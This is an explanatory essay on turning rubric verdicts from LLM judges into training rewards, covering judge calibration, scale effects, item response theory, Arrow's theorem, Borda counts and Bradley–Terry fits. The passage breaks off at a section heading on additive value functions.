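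Lyu and Thompson compared 33 judge configurations from six model families with 4,501 ratings by people who had worked in the relevant occupations. When a worker had rated two responses to the same task differently, 25 of the configurations picked the one the worker had rated higher at least 60 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The workers found 61.1 per cent of responses acceptable, while the judges accepted between 3.0 and 97.9 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B's average score was the closest to the workers', at 0.12 points higher on a nine-point scale, but it accepted 78.4 per cent of responses because its scores were less spread out and many lay near the cut-off.

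Each response had a rating from only one worker, so some of the disagreement about order must be noise. But random noise wouldn't push a judge's average consistently up or down, and all 33 averages differed significantly from the workers'. Even the best judge agreed with the workers on order only slightly more often than a simple statistical model trained on the words in the responses (65.8 per cent against 64.3).

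These errors directly affect a benchmark that reports the share of acceptable answers, because that share depends on where a judge places its scores. They would distort GRPO training only if they were uneven. The judge in the paralegal example scores 4 points lower than the worker throughout, and a constant shift has no effect in GRPO, so the judge would train a policy exactly as the worker would.

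Recalibration can correct judges' average scores without making the judges much better at telling one response from another. Lyu and Thompson used an increasing curve to map each judge's scores to the workers' ratings, which reduced the average error to 0.003 points or less for the 32 judges with nearly complete data. But the recalibrated scores explained at most 8.5 per cent of the variation in individual ratings.

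### Bunched scores and changing scales

Judges also tend to use only part of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate the preferred and the rejected answer to each of 5,000 questions, one answer at a time. On a scale from 1 to 10, two of the stronger judges gave even the rejected answers average scores between 7 and 8. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1 per cent of pairs and gave both answers the same score in 42.5 per cent. Its ties fell to 27.1 per cent on the scale from 1 to 10.

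Bunching doesn't prove that the steps are unequal, since most of the answers may be of similar quality, but it means that a few steps near the top determine most of the reward. If four answers get 9, 9, 9 and 10, GRPO gives the last an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. The 10 may be an accident. When Girrbach and colleagues had each judge rate the same answer ten times, the steadiest judges gave their most common rating only 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and the least steady 40 to 50 per cent.

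Girrbach and colleagues break ties by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probabilities that the judge assigns to them. A judge that assigns 60 per cent probability to 9 and 40 per cent to 10 returns 9.4. This and a related method improved the average accuracy of choosing the preferred answer by up to 5 percentage points. However, averaging treats the step from 9 to 10 as equal to the step from 1 to 2.

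If judges' scores measured a fixed quantity, changing the range of the scale would only change the units, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026) tested this with six judges that scored the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. The study converted all the scores to a common range and measured their agreement with a coefficient that reaches 1 when the scores are identical. The coefficient averaged 0.949 for ratings of toxic text, but only 0.740 for answers to the open-ended questions of MT-Bench, where it was 0.479 for Mistral 7B, a small judge. Some of the disagreement between scales may be ordinary variation between runs, because the judges sampled their scores at random.

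Across 150 items, agreement between the judges' average score and the average score of 12 human annotators was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.805 on the 0-to-10 scale and 0.840 on the 0-to-100 scale. Agreement didn't consistently rise or fall as the scale got finer. On MT-Bench the 0-to-10 scale did best, so a developer can't simply adopt the scale with the highest average agreement.

### When a judge sees many rules at once

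A yes/no verdict has only one threshold, but the rest of the prompt can move it. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six judges check 500 conversations against 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. Each judge checked the rules one at a time, then all together. In one conversation, an AI tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it was shown only that rule, but found no violations when it was shown all 57.

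Depending on the judge, between 64.9 and 78.9 per cent of the rules showed a statistically significant change, almost always towards leniency. Liao and colleagues also counted the conversations on which a judge's verdict on the whole set of rules contradicted its separate verdicts. This happened in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of conversations with two rules and 40 to 80 per cent with all 57. When the judges had to write a verdict on every rule before giving an overall one, the overall verdict almost always followed from these, so the contradictions came from changes in how they judged individual rules rather than from a failure to combine their findings. Requiring the written verdicts reduced the contradictions for three judges and increased them for two.

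Leniency can be justified, because one rule can legitimately affect the reading of another. On the project's website, Liao and colleagues describe a user who feels "a bit buzzed" and asks whether to take over driving from someone much drunker. The AI says yes. Given only the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour, GPT-OSS-120B flagged the reply as a violation. Given the full set of rules, it classed the reply as encouraging safer behaviour, which a reasonable person might accept. The melatonin verdict is harder to defend. The study has no list of correct verdicts, so it can measure inconsistency but not how often the lenient reading is wrong.

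Sachdeva and Boudol found a weaker effect in the same direction. Most of the eight models they retested flagged comments more readily when asked one question at a time instead of all ten together, though most of the shifts were small. A developer who puts every criterion in one prompt to save money may therefore get different totals from one who judges each criterion separately. Adding a criterion can also change the verdicts on the others. Since the shift was larger for some rules than for others, it can change which answer has the highest total.

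### The dispute over sum scores

Test designers have added up item scores for more than a century and still disagree about whether they should. In *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* (*Psychometrika*, 2025), Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom defend the practice against two lines of criticism. Henry Braun and Robert Mislevy had listed it among people's intuitive ideas about tests that lack scientific support, because a total loses information when a task requires several skills. Daniel McNeish and Melissa Wolf went further and argued for abandoning sum scores. In their view, a total is justified only if the test fits a restrictive statistical model, which real tests rarely do.

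Sijtsma and colleagues reply that the total score puts people in the right order under a wide variety of item response models. People with a higher total have more of the hidden quality as a group, in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, though individuals can be exceptions. For rubrics, this supports ranking answers by the number of criteria they meet, provided the criteria reflect one quality. But Sijtsma and colleagues use this result to justify the "ordinal use" of the total. GRPO also uses the size of the gaps between totals, which the result does not justify.

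Sijtsma and colleagues also make a more general defence, based on classical test theory, which divides each item's score into a true part and a random error and doesn't require the items to measure the same thing. The true total is the sum of the true parts, so it exists even for a rubric that mixes accuracy with politeness. They argue that the value of sum scores ultimately comes from predicting events and behaviour that matter in practice. A developer could meet that standard by showing that rubric totals predict which answers clinicians would use, but not by showing only that the total is well defined.

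A reliability coefficient does not show that the judge behind a total is accurate, either. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short science answers against lists of ten elements. A standard reliability coefficient, which measures how consistently the elements rank the answers, was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on verdicts known to be correct. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, changing how much the answers differed in quality moved this coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68, so it mostly describes the set of answers. It also did not reveal the judge's bias, which was to accept 10.4 per cent of the missing elements while rejecting only 0.1 per cent of those present.

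### When a weighted count is enough

Under stronger assumptions, a weighted count of yes/no verdicts contains everything that the verdicts reveal about the hidden quality. The two-parameter logistic model gives criterion i a difficulty b_i and a discrimination a_i, which is always positive. The probability of a yes for an answer of quality θ is

p_i = exp(a_i(θ − b_i)) / (1 + exp(a_i(θ − b_i)))

The difficulty is the quality at which a yes and a no are equally likely. The discrimination shows how sharply the probability rises around that point. Suppose also that verdicts on different criteria are independent once the quality is fixed. The probability of a whole set of verdicts s_i, each 1 or 0, is then the product of p_i for every yes and 1 − p_i for every no. Write T for the sum of a_i s_i. The product rearranges into three factors:

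exp(θT) × exp(−sum of a_i b_i s_i) × product of 1/(1 + exp(a_i(θ − b_i)))

The middle factor doesn't contain θ, so it doesn't affect the estimate of quality. The last factor doesn't contain the verdicts, so it is the same for every answer. The verdicts therefore affect the estimate only through the T in exp(θT), which makes T a sufficient statistic. Two answers with the same T provide the same evidence about their quality, whichever criteria they met, and an answer with a higher T has a higher estimated quality.

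If every criterion has the same discrimination, T is proportional to the number of criteria met. This is the Rasch model, and Sijtsma and colleagues say its treatment of the plain count should make critics of sum scores hesitate. Difficulty doesn't affect the ranking, even though meeting a hard criterion looks more impressive than meeting an easy one. Meeting only the hard criterion is rarer than meeting only the easy one, but by the same factor at every level of quality, so its rarity is no evidence of how good the answer is.

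The same reasoning applies to graded ratings. In the many-facet Rasch model, each step up the scale adds another θ to the exponent, so the sum of the ratings is a sufficient statistic for θ even when the thresholds are unevenly spaced. Answers A, B and C from the earlier medical example, with totals of 10, 11 and 12, would keep that order wherever the thresholds lay. The model can rank them, although the order of the ratings alone could not, because it assumes that all three criteria measure one quality and are equally good at detecting it.

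The total can still have unequal steps. Suppose a rubric has ten yes/no criteria of equal difficulty, each with a discrimination of 1. If an answer meets r of them, the best estimate of its quality, measured from that difficulty, is log(r / (10 − r)). Going from 5 to 6 raises the estimate by 0.41, and going from 8 to 9 raises it by 0.81. Three answers that meet 5, 7 and 9 criteria get GRPO advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22 from their totals, but −1.12, −0.19 and +1.31 from their estimated qualities. Training on the estimates therefore makes the middle answer slightly less likely, while training on the totals doesn't push it either way. An answer that meets all ten criteria has no finite estimate, so a practical method needs a further assumption to keep the estimate finite.

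### A reward from item response theory

Yazdani and colleagues turned this approach into a training method called Rubric Response Theory. A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the question and the criterion. The method then finds the quality level that best fits an answer's verdicts and uses it as the reward. A mild initial assumption that quality lies near the average keeps this estimate finite when an answer meets every criterion. The network keeps training on new verdicts as the policy changes.

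The method replaces the logistic curve with a similar one based on the normal distribution. A criterion's difficulty then affects the estimate, because an unexpected verdict has more influence. If an answer had only a 10 per cent chance of meeting a criterion, a yes has nine times as much influence on the estimate as a no. With all discriminations set to 1, the logistic curve tied every pair of medical answers that met equal numbers of criteria, while the normal curve separated 83.3 per cent of those pairs.

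Yazdani and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy, Qwen3.5-4B, on four sets of rubrics. Its answers met an average of 73.4 per cent of criteria after training on ordinary weighted totals, and 1.7 points more after training on estimated quality. With two other policies the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each result comes from one training run, so the gain on the first policy could be partly luck. Answers from all three policies were also shorter after training on estimated quality, by about 11 to 48 per cent on average. The clearer practical benefit is that the method needs less judging. It came within 0.1 points of ordinary training when it judged each group of answers on only the most informative half of the criteria.

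The evaluation counts criteria met, so it can't show whether the new reward tracks quality better than the old one. On these rubrics, replacing the stated points as a reward did not lower performance by the rubrics' own measure. The score weighted by the stated points also rose by 1.7 points on Qwen3.5-4B.

### Signs of quality and parts of quality

All these models treat criteria as signs of a single quality, much as fever and cough are signs of an infection. Borsboom, one of the sum score's defenders, argued in earlier work that a total measures an attribute only if the attribute is a common cause of the item scores. But the criteria in many rubrics are part of what makes an answer good, rather than signs that it is good. For example, adding a warning about overcorrection to an answer about bicarbonate improves the answer even if nothing else changes.

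When a developer removes a sign from a rubric, the estimate becomes less precise but still measures the same thing, just as a doctor can diagnose an infection without asking about the cough. Removing a part, however, changes what the rubric rewards. A method that saves money by judging only the most informative criteria can therefore change what is rewarded if it leaves out a part.

Sijtsma and colleagues note that models with one hidden quality require positive correlations between items, but parts of quality need not correlate positively. For example, completeness and brevity may both improve an answer, but gaining one often means losing the other. Yazdani and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics with explicit trade-offs may need a model with more than one quality, and Katoch and colleagues list their own model's single dimension as a limitation.

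Yazdani and colleagues' data allow a partial test. They hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the others. When only one of two answers to a question met the hidden criterion, the other verdicts identified it 65.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A simple average of the other verdicts did as well as the full model. Inconsistent judging can't explain much of the prediction error, because repeated verdicts differed from the majority only 1.27 per cent of the time. In a separate check, the estimated quality accounted for 73 to 85 per cent of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. The criteria are therefore only weakly related, and a single quality explains most of that relationship.

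Discrimination is the wrong weight for criteria that are parts of quality. Suppose "recommends a safe dose" has a stated weight of 5 but a discrimination of 0.5, because good and poor answers meet it at similar rates. "Shows the calculation" has a stated weight of 3 but a discrimination of 2, because careful answers usually include the calculation and careless ones don't. If one answer meets only the first criterion and another meets only the second, the answer with the safe dose scores higher on stated weights (5 to 3), while the answer with the calculation scores higher on discrimination (2 to 0.5). Weighting by discrimination is right for guessing which answer came from the more careful attempt, but a patient who will follow the advice needs the answer with the safe dose.

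Scoring with the normal curve can penalise a dangerous dose heavily if nearly every other answer avoids one, but only because the failure is rare. An equally rare formatting error with the same discrimination would receive the same penalty. The penalty would also change as training made unsafe doses more or less common, although the danger to the patient would not. Yazdani and colleagues draw this distinction themselves, describing rubric points as "how much a criterion should count" and their own parameters as what a verdict reveals. No model fitted to verdicts can determine how much a criterion should count, because verdicts show which criteria tend to occur together and contain no information about what each one is worth.

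## Can one criterion be weighed against another?

A developer can show that a judge's accuracy and clarity scales each have equal steps and still not know how many steps of clarity make up for a lost step of accuracy. Similarly, evenly spaced markings on a ruler and a thermometer don't determine how many centimetres are worth one degree. Economists had the same problem when they tried to add up the welfare of different people, and much of the theory that bears on rubrics comes from their work.

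### Levels, differences or neither

Accuracy and clarity can be compared by level, as in the claim that a 4 on clarity is as good as a 4 on accuracy, or by difference, as in the claim that a move from 3 to 4 on clarity is worth as much as the same move on accuracy. Someone can accept one claim and reject the other. A clinician might agree that "acceptable" accuracy and "acceptable" clarity are equally good, yet have no view on how improvements in the two compare. A sceptic rejects both kinds of comparison and compares answers only within each criterion.

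Different rules for combining scores require different comparisons. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, note that adding up people's welfare requires comparing their gains and losses, while judging a society by its worst-off member requires comparing their levels of welfare. Similarly, adding up rubric scores requires comparing differences across criteria, while judging an answer by its lowest score requires comparing levels. The table below adds 3 to every accuracy score for the three medical answers from earlier. This changes how accuracy levels compare with levels on the other criteria, but not the differences between answers on any criterion.

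| Answer | Accuracy, completeness, clarity | Total | Lowest score | Total after adding 3 | Lowest score after adding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 2, 3 | 10 | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| B | 3, 4, 4 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| C | 2, 5, 5 | 12 | 2 | 15 | 5 |

The order by total stays the same, but the answer with the highest minimum score changes from B to C. A weighted sum can therefore be used even if a 4 means different things on different criteria. The criteria must be *commensurable*, which means that someone can compare the size of a gain on one with the size of a loss on another.

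### When neither answer seems better

Some philosophers deny that such comparisons are always possible. Joseph Raz argued in the 1980s that two options can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. The best-known support for this view is the small-improvement argument, which Ruth Chang also uses.

Suppose C's low accuracy rating reflects slips in background detail, not a dangerous dose. A clinician reads A and C carefully and concludes that neither is better, because A is more reliable and C is more useful. Someone then corrects a spelling mistake in C, which makes it slightly better, but the clinician still doesn't judge it better than A. If A and C had been equally good, even a small improvement to C would have made it better than A. So they were not equally good, and none of the three usual relations (better, worse, equal) holds between them.

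A total cannot represent this outcome. Either one answer has the higher total or the two tie, and even the smallest extra credit for one answer breaks a tie.

One reply is that one answer is better, but the clinician doesn't know which. Similarly, someone judging two boulders by eye may be unable to tell which is heavier, even after adding a pebble to one, although one of them is heavier. This reply is less convincing for answers, because the clinician may already know every relevant fact about both.

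Another reply, which John Broome has defended, is that "better" is vague. With even steps, A beats C only if a step of accuracy is worth more than about 1.67 steps of the other criteria. Suppose reasonable clinicians put the rate anywhere from 1 to 3. Neither answer then wins at every reasonable rate. A spelling correction worth a tenth of a step raises the threshold to 1.70, which is still inside the range, so the corrected version of C doesn't win at every reasonable rate either. As in the argument, the small improvement doesn't settle which answer is better, even though the answers are comparable at each particular rate.

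Chang accepts that A is neither better than C, worse than C, nor equal to it, but argues that the two are still comparable through a fourth relation called parity. The argument starts with an answer that is as clear as C but so inaccurate that A is plainly better. If its accuracy improves in tiny steps, this answer eventually matches C. No single tiny step seems able to turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so A and C must be comparable too. Critics object that this reasoning resembles the ancient paradox in which removing one grain at a time never stops a heap from being a heap.

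Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, accept the orthodox view that any two things are comparable in overall quality, and cite a long defence of it by Cian Dorr, Nebel and Jake Zuehl. Vagueness seems the most useful explanation for rubrics. It fits both the clinician's hesitation and the easy cases, such as comparing a clear answer that has one wrong date with an unreadable one that has no errors. It also suggests testing whether an order holds across the range of clinicians' rates. If those rates ran only from 1 to 1.4, C would beat both A and B at every rate, and the developer could rely on that order without fixing the exact rate. With a range from 1 to 3, no pair among the three answers keeps the same order throughout.

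### Criteria as voters

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about combining voters' rankings into one. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of science, applied it in 2011 to the choice between scientific theories by treating each criterion as a voter. Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, illustrates the idea with two ancient accounts of the heavens. "Ms Accuracy" prefers Ptolemy's, and "Mr Simplicity" prefers the older one by Eudoxus. For a rubric, the voters are accuracy, completeness and clarity, and Arrow's conditions are these:

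| Condition | What it requires of the rule |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | It works however the criteria rank the answers. |
| Unanimity | If every criterion ranks one answer above another, so does the rule. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two answers depends only on how each criterion orders those two. |
| Non-dictatorship | No criterion gets its way on every pair regardless of the others. |

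Arrow proved that, with at least three answers, no rule that ranks them all without cycles can meet all four conditions. Majority voting among the criteria, for example, can produce a cycle. Suppose answer X scores 3 for accuracy, 1 for completeness and 2 for clarity; Y scores 2, 3 and 1; and Z scores 1, 2 and 3. Then X beats Y on two criteria, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two.

A weighted sum never produces a cycle, and it works for any set of scores. With positive weights it respects unanimity, and it has no dictator unless one weight is overwhelming. By Arrow's theorem it must therefore violate independence. For example, if answer C's scores fell from 2, 5, 5 to 2, 3, 4, C would still trail A on accuracy and lead on completeness and clarity, so each criterion would order the two answers as before. But A would now win by 10 to 9, because the sum depends on the size of each lead, which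 Arrow's condition forbids.

Most people would want a rule to consider the size of a lead, so this violation looks harmless, but such a rule needs more information than rankings provide. Stegenga separates Arrow's condition into three parts: third options don't matter, scores carry only order, and scores on different criteria can't be compared. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that a rule can avoid Arrow's result by using richer information, but that dropping the restriction to order is not enough. Even if each criterion had perfectly equal steps, a similar impossibility theorem would hold if those steps couldn't be compared across criteria.

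Stegenga's holiday example shows why. Alexa rates France 1 and Germany 3, and Beth rates France 2 and Germany 1, so Germany wins 4 to 3. But Beth's numbers may be on a different scale from Alexa's. Multiplying them by 3 preserves all the information about Beth's own preferences, yet France then wins 7 to 6. Similarly, a developer who proves that the steps within each criterion's scale are equal still doesn't know how a step on one scale compares with a step on another.

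### Where an exchange rate could come from

Okasha hoped that scientists sometimes have the information that Sen's escape requires. One example is the Akaike information criterion, which statisticians use to choose between models of the same data. It combines simplicity and fit in a single score:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, L is the probability of the data if the model is true, and lower scores are better. The formula gives one extra parameter the same weight as a loss of exactly one unit of log-probability. A model with three parameters and a log-probability of −50 scores 106. One with five parameters and a log-probability of −47 scores 104, which is better because the three-unit gain in log-probability outweighs the two extra parameters.

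Stegenga answers that such cases are too narrow to rescue theory choice in general. In the 1940s biologists debated whether genes consisted of protein or DNA, and neither theory had parameters to count. Fruitfulness, another common criterion, probably allows only a ranking. Even measures of accuracy depend on a convention, since statisticians usually add up squared errors but could add up fourth powers. Okasha's other example is Bayesian reasoning, which multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. Stegenga objects that this either replaces the original criteria or needs a rule for turning them into probabilities, to which Arrow's theorem would also apply.

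These objections are strong against a general method for all of science, but weaker against a rubric for one medical question. The Akaike criterion can weigh simplicity against fit because both affect how well a model predicts new data. A medical rubric could set its weights in a similar way if we had evidence of how much each criterion contributes to a patient's recovery. Stegenga's doubts apply more strongly to creative writing, because originality and coherence don't obviously serve a shared goal that could determine their relative weights.

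### Criteria on different kinds of scale

Many rubrics mix types of scale. One might combine a five-level accuracy rating, which is ordinal, with the length of the answer in words, which is a ratio scale. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya for such cases, in which the criteria are divided into groups. Criteria within a group share a scale type and may be comparable with one another, but criteria from different groups are not comparable.

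The conditions resemble Arrow's, except that the rule may use the scores themselves. It must rank at least three answers without cycles for every possible set of scores, and the order of any two answers may depend only on their own scores. Two answers with equal scores on every criterion must tie, and an answer that is better than another on every criterion must rank above it. Continuity requires that arbitrarily small changes in scores not reverse the ranking. The ranking must also stay the same under any admissible relabelling of each group's scores, even if different groups are relabelled in different ways.

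Under these conditions, as Hedden and Nebel present the result, one group of criteria determines the whole ranking, and the other groups don't even break ties. If the criteria within that group aren't comparable with one another, a single criterion determines the ranking.

To see why with two criteria, suppose a reference answer scores 0 on both accuracy and brevity, and a second answer scores 1 on accuracy and −1 on brevity. Every scale type in the theorem lets us multiply one criterion's scores alone by any positive number. If the second answer beats the reference, an answer with 0.001 and −1,000 must beat it too, because the two pairs differ only by rescaling. Any gain in accuracy, however small, would then outweigh any loss of brevity. If the second answer loses, any loss of brevity outweighs any gain in accuracy. A tie is impossible, because an answer with 2 and −0.5 would also have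 to tie with the reference, although it is better on both criteria than the second answer. When the second answer wins, continuity means it can't suddenly become worse than the reference as its gain in accuracy shrinks to zero, so brevity doesn't count at all.

Hedden and Nebel consider several ways to avoid the problem. A rule that drops continuity can use some criteria only as tie-breakers, or alternate between groups in a more complicated way, but they find such rules too extreme for most purposes. A rule that may leave some pairs unranked can rely on dominance alone, but that gives GRPO no reward. Majority rule allows cycles. One could also claim that the groups are comparable, but Hedden and Nebel find it "nonsensical" to compare how much someone knows with how much pleasure they feel.

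They prefer to reject the condition about relabelling, because it confuses a change of units with a change in the world. Suppose two people measure the same objects, and one person's numbers are all twice the other's. They may disagree about how big the objects are, or one may be using inches and the other half-inches. A framework that records only the numbers can't distinguish these cases.

Morreau and Weymark show that the confusion can produce contradictory demands. Two people have welfare of 40 and 70 under policy x, and 50 each under policy y. A government prefers the policy with the larger sum, unless someone falls below a fixed minimum, in which case it gives priority to the worse-off person. It therefore prefers x. Now everyone's welfare halves, to 20 and 35 under x and 25 each under y. Both policies leave someone below the minimum, so the government prefers y. If a statistician then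 halves the unit of measurement, the numbers return to 40, 70, 50 and 50. A rule that depends only on the numbers must switch back to x, although nobody's welfare has changed since it chose y.

The same distinction applies to the rubric with accuracy levels and word counts. Suppose the developer decides that moving from "minor errors" to "no errors" is worth 50 words. Someone who measures length in characters must convert the 50 words to characters too, and the ranking then stays the same. The theorem's condition also requires the ranking to stay the same when answers actually become six times as long, because the numbers look identical in the two cases. There is no obvious reason why a real increase in length should leave the ranking unchanged.

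Hedden and Nebel replace the numbers with the degrees of quality those numbers represent. A rule can then assign a number to each ordered level and a fixed unit to each of the other criteria, and add the results. This rule meets every condition except the one about relabelling, and no single criterion always overrides the others. They offer it only as an illustration and don't defend any particular way of combining criteria. They also acknowledge possible defences of the relabelling condition, such as the claim that nobody could know the correct ranking if it depended on differences nobody can detect.

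Their reply shows that sums over mixed scales are possible, but not which sum a developer should use. The developer still has to justify the value given to each level, and each level must mean the same thing across prompts.

### Keeping only each criterion's ranking

If exchange rates are hard to justify, a developer might try to avoid them by keeping only the order in which each criterion ranks the answers. The oldest method of this kind is the Borda count. On each criterion, an answer gets one point for every other answer it outranks and half a point for every tie. The developer then adds the points across criteria.

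| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

C wins, as it did with the original totals. The method also has an advantage over summing. Raising the top level of accuracy from 5 to 8 put A first in the sum, but it doesn't change the Borda counts, because the order on each criterion stays the same.

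Suppose the policy also writes three copies of a weak answer, W, which scores 2 for accuracy, 1 for completeness and 1 for clarity.

| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| C | 1.5 | 5 | 5 | 11.5 |
| Each copy of W | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |

B now wins, although neither B's scores nor C's have changed. On accuracy, B beats all three copies of W while C only ties with them, so B's lead over C has grown from 1 point to 2.5. C's lead over B on each of the other criteria is still 1 point. A step of accuracy has in effect become more valuable because the policy wrote some bad answers. The ordinary totals still put C first with 12, ahead of B with 11 and each copy of W with 4.

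The Borda count therefore violates Arrow's independence condition because its ranking of two answers can depend on other answers, whereas the sum violates it because its ranking can depend on how far one answer outscores the other on a criterion. When GRPO uses ordinary totals, the rest of the group can change the two answers' advantages but not which answer gets the higher one.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a language model's output tends to cluster around a few kinds of answer, so a sample often contains many variants of the same one. Exact copies are easy to merge, but paraphrases are not, and the number of paraphrases in a sample depends largely on chance.

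### Win rates as rewards

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) train on a reward of this type. A frozen copy of the original policy judges which of two answers is better on one criterion. An answer's reward on that criterion is its win rate against the rest of the group, which is its Borda count divided by the number of other answers. The total reward is a weighted sum of the answer's win rates across criteria.

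The weights change on a schedule as training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. With four criteria, a win on the newest counts as much as three wins on older ones. When a fifth is added, the fourth criterion's weight drops from 1/2 to 1/8. The schedule helps the policy learn each new criterion quickly, but the fourth criterion is still as important to readers as it was before its weight dropped.

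The method worked well for short fiction. In human evaluations, a policy with 4 billion parameters had a win rate of 70.5 per cent against its untrained version. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares stories, its win rate was 73.9 per cent, compared with 57.5 per cent for a policy trained on one absolute score per answer from a judge with the whole rubric. The two policies differed in both the type of judgement and the schedule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using win rates.

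Win rates also don't measure the overall quality of a group of answers. If the judge picks a winner in every pair, the average win rate on each criterion is one half. If every answer in one group gave a dangerous dose and every answer in another gave a safe one, the two groups would receive the same accuracy rewards, provided the judge ranked the answers in the same order. A narrow win also counts the same as a wide one.

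*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps some information about how much better one answer is than another. The method compares each answer with a reference answer drawn at random from the group. A judge scores the comparison from −2 to 2 on each criterion, and a formula takes the weighted average of the scores. Suppose B is the reference, and the judge finds A much more accurate (2), much less complete (−2) and somewhat less clear (−1). With equal weights, A's reward is −1/3.

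Jia and colleagues argue that this avoids the need for absolute scores that mean the same thing across prompts and criteria. It does, but the average still treats a large lead on accuracy as exactly cancelling a large deficit in completeness. It also treats a verdict of 2 as twice a verdict of 1, which again assumes equal steps. And because the judge writes new criteria and weights for each pair, the trade-offs between criteria may differ between A's reward and C's, even when both are compared with the same reference answer.

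### Fitting a utility for each criterion

RLVR², a method that Fan and colleagues describe and test, turns each criterion's scores into wins, ties and losses between answers. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results for each criterion. The model gives every answer i a number u_i, its utility, such that

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_i − u_j)))

The method averages an answer's utilities across criteria to get its reward. These utilities come from the same wins and losses as ranks do, though they look more like measurements. Halpern and colleagues set out a theorem that if every answer can have any utility, and the model is fitted to how often each answer beats every other, the best fit ranks the answers in the order of their Borda counts. This is because the best fit makes an answer's predicted share of wins equal its actual share, and the predicted share rises with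 the answer's utility. The theorem concerns disagreements between human annotators, but the mathematics is the same when the voters are criteria. A single fit to the pooled results of all three criteria would therefore put B first in the group with the three copies of W.

RLVR² fits each criterion separately, which can also make the best-fitting utility infinite. When one answer beats every other on a criterion, raising its utility always improves the fit. Any such method needs an extra rule to keep the utilities finite, and that rule can decide the winner. If the rule penalizes the squares of the utilities, a strong penalty makes them nearly proportional to the Borda counts, so B beats C in the group with the copies. A weak penalty spaces the ranks on each criterion almost evenly, however many answers share a rank, so C wins. Neither the rubric nor the judge's verdicts determine how strong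 the penalty should be.

Fan and colleagues compared RLVR² with a plain average of the judge's raw scores. The table gives the percentage of groups in which each method put all the answers in the correct order.

| Judge | Test set | Average of raw scores | RLVR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PointRubric | 75.30 | 65.95 |
| Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6 | 14.87 | 13.81 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PointRubric | 84.89 | 84.65 |
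| Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6 | 36.99 | 38.76 |

The methods did about equally well with the larger judge, but RLVR² was clearly worse on one test set with the smaller judge. This is probably because ranking turns every tiny difference in a judge's confidence into a full win, even between two answers that both meet the criterion. The test can't show which method trades criteria correctly, because its "correct" order is the number of criteria each answer meets, which assumes that all criteria count equally.

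### The exchange rate inside a ranking

Averaging rankings hides the need for comparable units. Before the developer applies any weights, moving up one place in accuracy counts as much as moving up one place in clarity. But the improvement in accuracy needed to move up one place depends on how spread out the other answers in the group are. A trivial correction can overtake several answers if they are all almost equally accurate, while a major improvement may overtake none if they are far apart.

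In a sum, the exchange rate between criteria is at least visible, and a clinician can dispute it. With rankings, the rate varies from one group to the next and changes as the policy learns, without anyone having chosen it. A better reason for using comparisons, from Motwani and colleagues, is that a judge can often tell which of two answers is better even when it can't score either reliably. That reason concerns noise in the judge's verdicts, so a developer who accepts it still has to decide how much a win on each criterion is worth.

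## When a sum represents overall quality

Someone who can't say how many points of clarity are worth a point of accuracy may still be able to say which of two complete answers is better. Conjoint measurement starts from such overall judgements and works backwards to numbers for the separate criteria. The economist Gérard Debreu developed the approach in the early 1960s, as did the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, explain it for decisions that involve several criteria. Its central model is the additive value function:

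x is at least as good as y exactly when (sum of v_i(x_i)) ≥ (sum of v_i(y_i))

Here x_i is the level that answer x reaches on criterion i, and v_i(x_i) is the value of that level. If a person's judgements meet certain conditions, the values can be chosen so that their sums reproduce every judgement. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it is about deriving an overall ranking from separate rankings, and this method takes the overall ranking as its input.

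### Building values that add up

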